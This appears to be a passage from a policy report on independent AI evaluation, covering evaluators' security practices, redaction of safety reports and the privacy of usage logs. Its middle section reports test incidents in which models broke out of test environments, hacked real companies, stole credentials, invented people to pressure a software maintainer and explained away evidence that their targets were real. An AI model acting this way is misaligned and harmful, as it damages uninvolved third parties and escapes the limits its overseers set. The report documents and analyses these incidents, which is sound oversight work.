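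NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Narrower access is more secure, since someone who reviews one set of tests for six weeks can't leak the rest of the company's research, but it also means the assessors can't vouch for what they haven't seen.

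OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The six companies that Stan named have until 31 December 2026 to hire them. Anthropic's near-employee access and OpenAI's shorter, narrower projects could both count as keeping the pledge, so hiring an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may see.

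### How METR protects what it learns

METR has published an unusually full account of its precautions, which it last described as accurate in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (visible only to people on a particular project). Information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which company made them, is at the most restricted end.

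When a developer gives METR access to such a model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". People are less likely to say the real name in a café if they never say it in the office.

METR warns its staff about some slips that are easy to overlook. A meeting title in a calendar may appear on the screen outside the meeting room. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Denials can also leak information. If people know that METR is testing a model from one of three companies, an employee who says it isn't from two of them has revealed the third. New staff therefore practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

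METR backs up these habits with technical controls. Each document and chat channel is labeled with its confidentiality level, and staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it as shareable. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it queries or read its transcripts. They also work on a secret copy of METR's testing code, so that colleagues can't learn about the project from changes to the shared version.

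Staff must log in with a physical security key or a similar method that resists phishing, and most services accept only devices that METR has approved. METR's computers install updates automatically and run only approved programs. Some sensitive files stay encrypted until they reach an authorised device. Monitoring software checks for signs of a stolen account or unusual access to data, and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours.

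METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. It praises employees who handle secrets carefully and asks staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel. These reports matter because most careless remarks leave no technical trace, and staff would soon stop reporting lapses if the organisation punished them every time.

These safeguards contributed to a security certification called SOC 2 Type I, which assesses whether an organisation has designed suitable controls. It doesn't test how well they work over time, and the events of that spring were a better test of that. In March the separation between projects limited the damage, because the attacker entered the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive models. The device controls didn't help, since the server was the researcher's own and outside METR's system. In May the separation failed when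 sensitive results ended up in the wrong database.

METR has since banned or restricted some risky practices, hired a head of security and begun looking for a full-time security engineer. It had neither when it already held several companies' secrets, which suggests that evaluators' access had grown faster than their defences.

### When a test causes the damage

An evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators often have to test it without the filters that block harmful requests from the public. Otherwise they may learn only that the filters work. For the same reason, evaluators tell the model to attack a computer in many tests. In 2026 several of these attacks hit real targets.

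On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

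The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the made-up target, it attacked the real company instead. Over four runs, it obtained passwords and other credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

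In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry used by programmers. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. The model had noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It later dismissed this concern, partly because it took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as evidence that the setting was staged.

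In the third case, an unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on its own after concluding that the company was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but evaluators carry out so many runs that even a rate this low can still lead to incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions either.

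Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported a similar incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this time the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

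Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

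AISI found no harm in the outside world, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being alert. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself.

Checking that the test environment was offline would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but not the one at AISI, where internet access was intentional. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, so the check would not have been enough there either. The changes since then therefore go beyond fixing the internet connection.

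Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to keep the test offline by default and to verify this before each evaluation. Beforehand, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the challenge has a solution, because models often look for another way through when the intended target doesn't work, as happened at both Irregular and AISI. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

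Testers should also instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. If someone misconfigures the machine and the model can get online, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told there is no internet has a reason to treat every real website it reaches as part of the exercise.

AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its staff will now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking tests. But a model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a criminal with an internet connection. Anthropic's rules therefore allow exceptions where the company and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong.

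Better containment also doesn't explain why the models carried on. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. By the end of August it described them as both. It said the models had explained away evidence that the internet they were using was real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. If that is right, a model with this tendency could cause trouble wherever it runs without safeguards, whoever is running it.

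### Do outsiders add much to the risk?

Every evaluator is one more person an attacker could bribe, trick or hack. The usual reply is that AI companies already trust so many employees and contractors that a handful of evaluators makes little difference. For example, METR has six people inside Anthropic, while Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work in a single push in 2026.

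Contractors have already misused their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few workers at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview was available this way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

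This is a good reply where evaluators work on the developer's equipment and under the same controls as its staff. It is less convincing when they keep sensitive material on their own systems, since a small nonprofit usually can't defend itself as well as a large AI company. It also doesn't cover the case where one evaluator works for several competitors. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. It investigated the Hugging Face breach, and both Anthropic and AISI want it to review their incidents too. An ordinary Anthropic employee has no access to OpenAI's secrets, but an attacker who got deep enough into METR's systems might find material from both companies.

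Google has confirmed a similar case, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test that the evaluator Irregular ran in May, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). According to the same report, Irregular was also involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If several developers rely on the same few evaluators, one evaluator's mistake can affect all of them. Using more evaluators would reduce this danger, but it would also give more organizations access to secrets.

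Hacking tests would still be risky without outside evaluators, because developers run them too. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found additional misconfigured environments that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. AISI, an outside evaluator, stopped its runaway agents much sooner than Anthropic found its own incidents.

Still, the comparison with employees and contractors covers only risks to the developer, which can weigh them against the benefits of being evaluated. The companies that the models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and it makes no difference to them whether the people running it worked for the developer or for someone else.

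## What do public safety reports give away, and who decides what is withheld?

Most of what evaluators and developers learn about a model stays private, but some of it appears in public reports. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In a risk report, a company makes a broader case about how dangerous its models are and what it is doing about the danger. Developers also publish incident reports, such as those on the break-ins of summer 2026, and researchers publish the questions they use to test models.

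A public safety report can contain an information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spread, so a developer sometimes has good reason to redact. But the developer can give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which kind of information was removed.

### What attackers could learn

Suppose a system card reported that a filter blocked 99% of dangerous biology questions in English but only 80% in another language. Regulators would want to know this, but an attacker could use it to choose which language to write in. If the developer can fix the weakness, it can publish the details afterwards. In April 2024, after warning other developers, Anthropic described how filling a prompt with a long series of made-up conversations could get round the safeguards of several companies' models.

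Dangerous knowledge about biology or chemistry is harder to handle because a poison can't be patched the way software can. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They published an account of the experiment but withheld the list of molecules. Readers could still understand the danger, although the account may also have given someone the idea of trying it.

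Published test questions can also give away dangerous information. WMDP, a 2024 set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, was designed to measure whether a model had knowledge useful for building weapons. Its questions cover related knowledge instead of the most dangerous facts, and sensitive questions were removed before release. This made the set safer to publish but a less direct measure of the danger.

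There is no well-documented case of someone carrying out a serious attack using information from a system card. This is only weak evidence that such reports are harmless, since an attacker has no reason to say where an idea came from.

The better-documented harm is to the tests themselves. Test questions published online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the answers. Published transcripts can also affect how a model behaves. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that an early version of the model had picked up details of a fictional scenario from the company's research on deceptive models, because transcripts from that research had got into the training data. Anthropic noticed and corrected the problem, but a verifier relying on a contaminated test could easily be falsely reassured.

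Incident reports have also done some good. If OpenAI had kept quiet about its models' break-in to avoid giving attackers ideas, Anthropic might have taken longer to check its own test runs and find the incidents it had missed.

### What rivals could learn

Rivals are interested in different details, such as how much computing power a company spends on each stage of training and which methods worked. A rival that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it.

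The clearest evidence of copying concerns models' written reasoning, often called reasoning traces. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning an openly available model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. This showed that a fairly small number of traces could transfer a useful skill to a model that already had most of the necessary knowledge.

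The reasoning traces used in the s1 experiment came from querying Gemini, not from a safety report. A system card that quotes a dozen short passages of reasoning gives a rival very little to train on. Releasing all the transcripts from a large investigation would be riskier. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used more transcripts than s1 had examples, although transcripts of hacking would be poorly suited to teaching mathematics.

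Companies withhold much more than reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training method and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic gave similar reasons in October 2026, saying that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity can apply to almost anything a company does well, so outsiders need some way to check how a company uses it as a reason to withhold information. A November 2026 report by METR shows how difficult that can be.

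### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of further AI. If models do more of the work of building their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's material included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area and forecasts for a future model.

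METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, but with substantial uncertainty. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected.

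Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious reason, given what METR had seen. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and publishing information that could speed up research would have worked against that. Anthropic would also have lost its advantage over competitors. Safety and commercial interest were both reasons to withhold the information, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

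A less charitable explanation for the redactions is that Anthropic wanted to hide bad news. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. But Anthropic let METR publish its most worrying conclusion, and later said it broadly agreed with the report. That makes a cover-up of the overall result unlikely, though it doesn't show that every redaction was necessary.

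The redactions affect how confident a reader can be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the evidence that remained. In its main public calculation, METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

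A speedup of 1.1 would change almost nothing, while a speedup of 2.9 would fit a year's progress into about four months. METR considered a figure close to 2 most likely, partly because of evidence it couldn't publish, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement on this "much more than would be ideal".

Some weaker evidence was published. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, the average estimate among Anthropic's staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether progress would keep speeding up.

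### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also seen the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Brinsa compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private one, it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

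The public wording described the central estimate accurately, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been accurate for an estimate of 1.3, so readers could not tell that the estimate was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Trade secrecy seems unlikely to explain the choice of words. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from "roughly two" that it didn't learn from "not yet by a factor of 2", but someone deciding whether to worry would learn a good deal. In fairness to Anthropic, 1.97 came from a single indicator, and the company thought its overall estimate was probably too high. The wording may have been careless rather than calculated. Either way, the public got the more reassuring version, and found this out only because an outsider with access to the private version pointed it out.

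In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

An earlier review, METR (2026), examined the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

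Both cases could have happened without anyone lying. A company that writes its own safety report, chooses the evidence and decides what to leave out has many small opportunities to make things look better than they are.

### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

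The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not necessarily justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also said that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals will learn its methods, and members of Parliament don't build AI models. Giving MPs the report would still carry some risk, since they or their staff could leak it or be hacked. Anthropic didn't discuss in its letter whether safeguards such as a secure reading room could make that risk acceptable. The company had already shown the evidence to METR, which had two security lapses that spring, so Anthropic evidently thought some outside access was worth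 the risk.

Opinions differ on how much of this evidence the public should see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also urged the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

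In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Scientists could then form their own opinions, and the public could tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Companies would benefit too, because they find it hard to share detailed information privately with competitors and mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

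Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some trade secrets. Her argument for openness is strongest for safety methods, such as how a company monitors its models, because everyone is safer if competitors copy them. It is weaker for evidence about what makes AI research faster, which Anthropic says it fears competitors will copy. METR's assessment was about research speed, so openness was especially hard to argue for in that case.

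### What Anthropic was allowed to remove

The terms for the November assessment let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, which covered almost everything METR had access to. The terms Anthropic announced for embedded evaluators in mid-October were narrower and allowed redactions only in specified categories. METR began the assessment two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

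Anthropic had different powers under its other arrangements with METR that autumn. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could then edit. Under the terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could block publication altogether.

| What METR published in 2026 | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
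|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Block publication or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes |
| Review of its section on automated research, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
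| Assessment of research speed-up, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which it could have stopped from being published, but made many redactions to the November assessment, over which it had less power. This is probably because the October review relied only on Anthropic's risk report, while the November assessment drew on detailed measurements of how the company trains its models. Counting redactions is a poor way to compare companies' openness, because the amount a company removes depends heavily on what the evaluator has seen, and a company that shows its evaluators nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

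The November terms did give METR one important protection, the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the weaker evidence it could publish was all it had.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both let AI developers withhold sensitive information from the public, but they give regulators different amounts of access to it.

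California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies, and a report when they release a new model. A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

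This makes it harder to hide that something is missing. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and the stored text might become evidence. But the developer makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, and the law doesn't require anyone to check that decision before publication. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A summary can have the same weakness as the August wording, because someone at the company chooses what goes in it.

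The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. The office gets the full text unless national security law requires the company to remove something. The public gets at most a summary. Companies have to publish it only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

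The Californian approach gives the public more information than the European one, which gives more to a regulator. An EU official might notice that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97, provided the company's report contained the underlying numbers. A Californian reader would have to hope that the attorney general would investigate.

Neither the Californian law nor the European code fully covers METR's assessment. The Californian law requires developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish to comply with it, but this duty doesn't extend to an outside evaluator's report. The European code doesn't automatically give officials everything that a company shows its evaluators. METR could describe the redactions because its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to, and another evaluator might not get the same terms.

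### Four ways to withhold less

Tiered release, in which different readers get different versions of a report, is an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. The public might get the conclusions and a summary of the evidence, while vetted researchers get more and a regulator gets everything. Anthropic has used a simple form of this. METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it had received drafts both with and without the redactions. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

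Tiered release suits information that would be dangerous if widely known but is useful to a few experts, such as the details of a biology test. However, each additional tier adds a place from which the information could be stolen, and a regulator with full reports from every leading company would be a very attractive target. Readers with the least access still have to trust those with more.

Delayed release makes information public only after it has become less dangerous or less valuable. Computer security researchers have long used this method. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline matters because a company without one can keep finding reasons to delay.

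Delaying publication would probably work well for many of the training details in METR's assessment, since a secret about the models of October 2026 should be worth much less to competitors a year later. But the information also becomes less useful for oversight. About three months passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's comments on it. If development is twice as fast as it used to be, Anthropic made as much progress in those three months as it once made in six. Delay also doesn't help with a poison recipe, which may be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now.

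A right to describe redactions is the easiest of the four to adopt because it doesn't require the company to show its secrets to anyone new. The evaluator might write that it had seen three measurements of research speed, that the company had removed two, and that its conclusion would be much less certain without them. Readers would then know how much of the argument is missing. They still couldn't tell whether the evaluator had interpreted the hidden measurements correctly, and METR's experience shows that even a description can sometimes reveal too much.

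The last option is to have a neutral party review the redactions, because the company benefits from secrecy and the evaluator may want to be invited back. Evaluators also may not see this review as their job. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of its February report.

Judges already do something similar when they privately read a disputed document and decide whether one side may keep it secret. A panel for AI reports could ask the company to explain each redaction, reject those that only avoid embarrassment, and suggest less revealing wording for the rest, such as "roughly two", which it could have approved in an afternoon.

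Harder decisions would need people who can judge whether a training detail would help a competitor, and most such people work for competitors. Retired researchers and government scientists could do some of the work, under conflict-of-interest rules like those evaluators already follow. The panel would also need a legal right to see the full text, because otherwise a company could refuse to hand it over, as Anthropic initially did with Parliament.

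These methods work better together. For METR's assessment, Anthropic could give the full text to a public body in confidence now, let a panel check the redactions, and agree on a date for publishing whatever has lost its commercial value. Competitors would learn little from this in the short term. Anthropic would give up the most, since it would lose the final say over what stays secret.

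## Can usage records kept for accountability become surveillance?

Usage records mostly contain the secrets of a company's customers, whereas a safety report mostly contains the company's own. The customers have no say when the company and a verifier agree on terms. A regulator may have a good reason to want these records, such as checking that the company cuts off people who ask for help with nerve agents. But anyone who can search the records for those requests can also use them to identify union organisers.

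### What AI companies already record

AI companies measure every customer's use because they charge for it. They count tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The counts include none of the conversation's text, but they are enough for a verifier who only wants to know how heavily a customer uses a model.

A company needs an identity check to find out who a customer is. Using documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all link requests to an account, and that Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances. These practices fall short of the bank-style checks proposed for cloud companies. Such checks suit a customer that rents thousands of chips for months, but are harder to apply to millions of people who each ask a few questions. Without them, however, someone whose account the company has closed for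 misuse can open another.

A verifier needs the prompts and answers to find out what customers do with a model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse of its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Google's cloud service keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 90 days, or 60 for some especially capable models. Business customers can often get better privacy terms. OpenAI lets some of them have logs that leave out the content, or no logs at all. That protects their secrets, but misuse by these customers may go unrecorded.

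Companies also run classifiers, programs that flag suspicious messages, and may slow down or close an account that gets too many flags. Though only a few bytes long, a flag can harm a person more than the message itself, because it records a suspicion without the context that might explain the message.

Agent logs can reveal the most, because an AI agent works through other software and its log may list the emails it opened, the files it changed and the commands it ran. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of these logs so that their own systems can detect tampering. Ansari rated this signing the most robust of the twenty mechanisms in the taxonomy, although outsiders can't yet use it to check what an agent did.

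Courts and police can demand whatever records exist. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to read stored messages, but they can get a customer's name and billing details without one. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other without a warrant, even if the people who wrote them aren't suspected of anything. Newspapers got millions of ChatGPT conversations this way.

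### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. The *Times* and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days, so the news organisations feared the evidence was disappearing.

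In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May OpenAI still hadn't said that it would. She therefore ordered it to preserve from then on all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

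OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought the court could infer that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may well be true, but many other people delete chats about their health or marriage.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered people on ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, along with most businesses using the API. It did not cover the versions for large companies and universities, and it did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement because OpenAI had never stored their chats. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

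The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after OpenAI reached a deal with the newspapers. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that under the deal OpenAI would still hold what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It would also keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. A chat that an American deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist.

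The newspapers also wanted chats that they could search themselves. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that they first demanded 1.4 billion chats, but the dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers. Wang rejected the offer, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Stein upheld her decision and dismissed OpenAI's argument about users' privacy.

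In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the newspapers' expert that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the outputs contained relevant information, or between 200 and 1,200 chats out of 20 million. The newspapers denied conceding that the rest were irrelevant, and Wang sided with them. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described these as anonymous and recently discovered.

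OpenAI removed or masked personal details in the 20 million chats and restricted copying and printing. These precautions help, but a chat about an unusual illness or job may identify its author without a name. According to OpenAI, both Wang and the *Times* had also relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case. One company's decision to produce its users' chats can thus make it harder for the next company to refuse.

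The people who wrote these chats had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had written them to get answers from a chatbot. The preservation order went further than ordinary function creep because it made OpenAI keep records it would otherwise have destroyed. The company's 30-day limit on keeping chats applied only if no court ordered otherwise.

The newspapers were verifiers of a kind, since they were trying to check OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep evidence from them. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of deleting billions of chats or making them unsearchable, and of redacting the sample until it was "unusable". OpenAI disputes the accusations, but a prover can use its users' privacy as an excuse to withhold evidence, just as it can use trade secrets.

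### A million false alarms a day

Companies could read fewer messages by using a classifier to pick out the dangerous ones. How well this works depends heavily on how rare dangerous messages are. Suppose people send an AI service a billion messages a day and one in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the dangerous messages and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| Messages per day | Sent | Flagged | Not flagged |
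|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999,999,000 | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

Dangerous messages are so rare that if a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent messages, only about one in 1,100 of the messages it flags is dangerous. For even half of the flagged messages to be dangerous, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent message in 1.1 million.

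If reviewers took a minute over each flagged message and read for seven hours a day, the company would need about 2,400 of them every day. Each would see a dangerous message only about once every two or three days, which makes it hard to stay alert. Even if they judged 99% of messages correctly, they would wrongly confirm about 10,000 innocent messages a day, along with roughly 890 dangerous ones. If the company reported all of these to the police, more than nine in ten reports would be about innocent messages.

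Strangers would also have read a million private messages that day. Some users already object to human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent.

Reviewers could read fewer messages by looking only at accounts that are flagged repeatedly. If each user in the example sends ten messages a day, there are 100 million users. Suppose reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a week. If the classifier's mistakes were random, only about 5,000 innocent accounts would qualify each week, instead of seven million innocent messages. Real mistakes aren't random, so a toxicologist or a crime writer might qualify every week. The company would also have to keep a running record of each user's flags,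 which means storing more information about people even though reviewers read fewer messages.

### Checking chats that nobody can read

Software could do the checking where the company's staff can't look. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how this might work using trusted execution environments. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

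The model and the classifiers would run inside the isolated area. Before sending a message, the user's app would get an attestation from the hardware and compare the software's fingerprint with one for code that outsiders could inspect. If the two matched, the app would open an encrypted connection ending inside the isolated area. Every message would have to pass through the classifiers. If one flagged a message, the software would send it to a second private system, which would apply its own published rules to determine the response.

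The software would also record how much computing each request used, and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody could secretly alter. For services with an age limit, an outside identity checker could supply a zero-knowledge proof that the user was old enough, so the company would never have to link a name to a chat. An auditor could check the attestation as the user's app does, without seeing any messages. Gloria Z suggests that auditors could also use this method to check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance.

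The second system could filter out many of the false alarms. In the example, a second classifier as good as the first would confirm 810 of the 900 dangerous messages and only about 1,000 of the million innocent ones. But this assumes the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a novelist's question about poisons could easily fool both.

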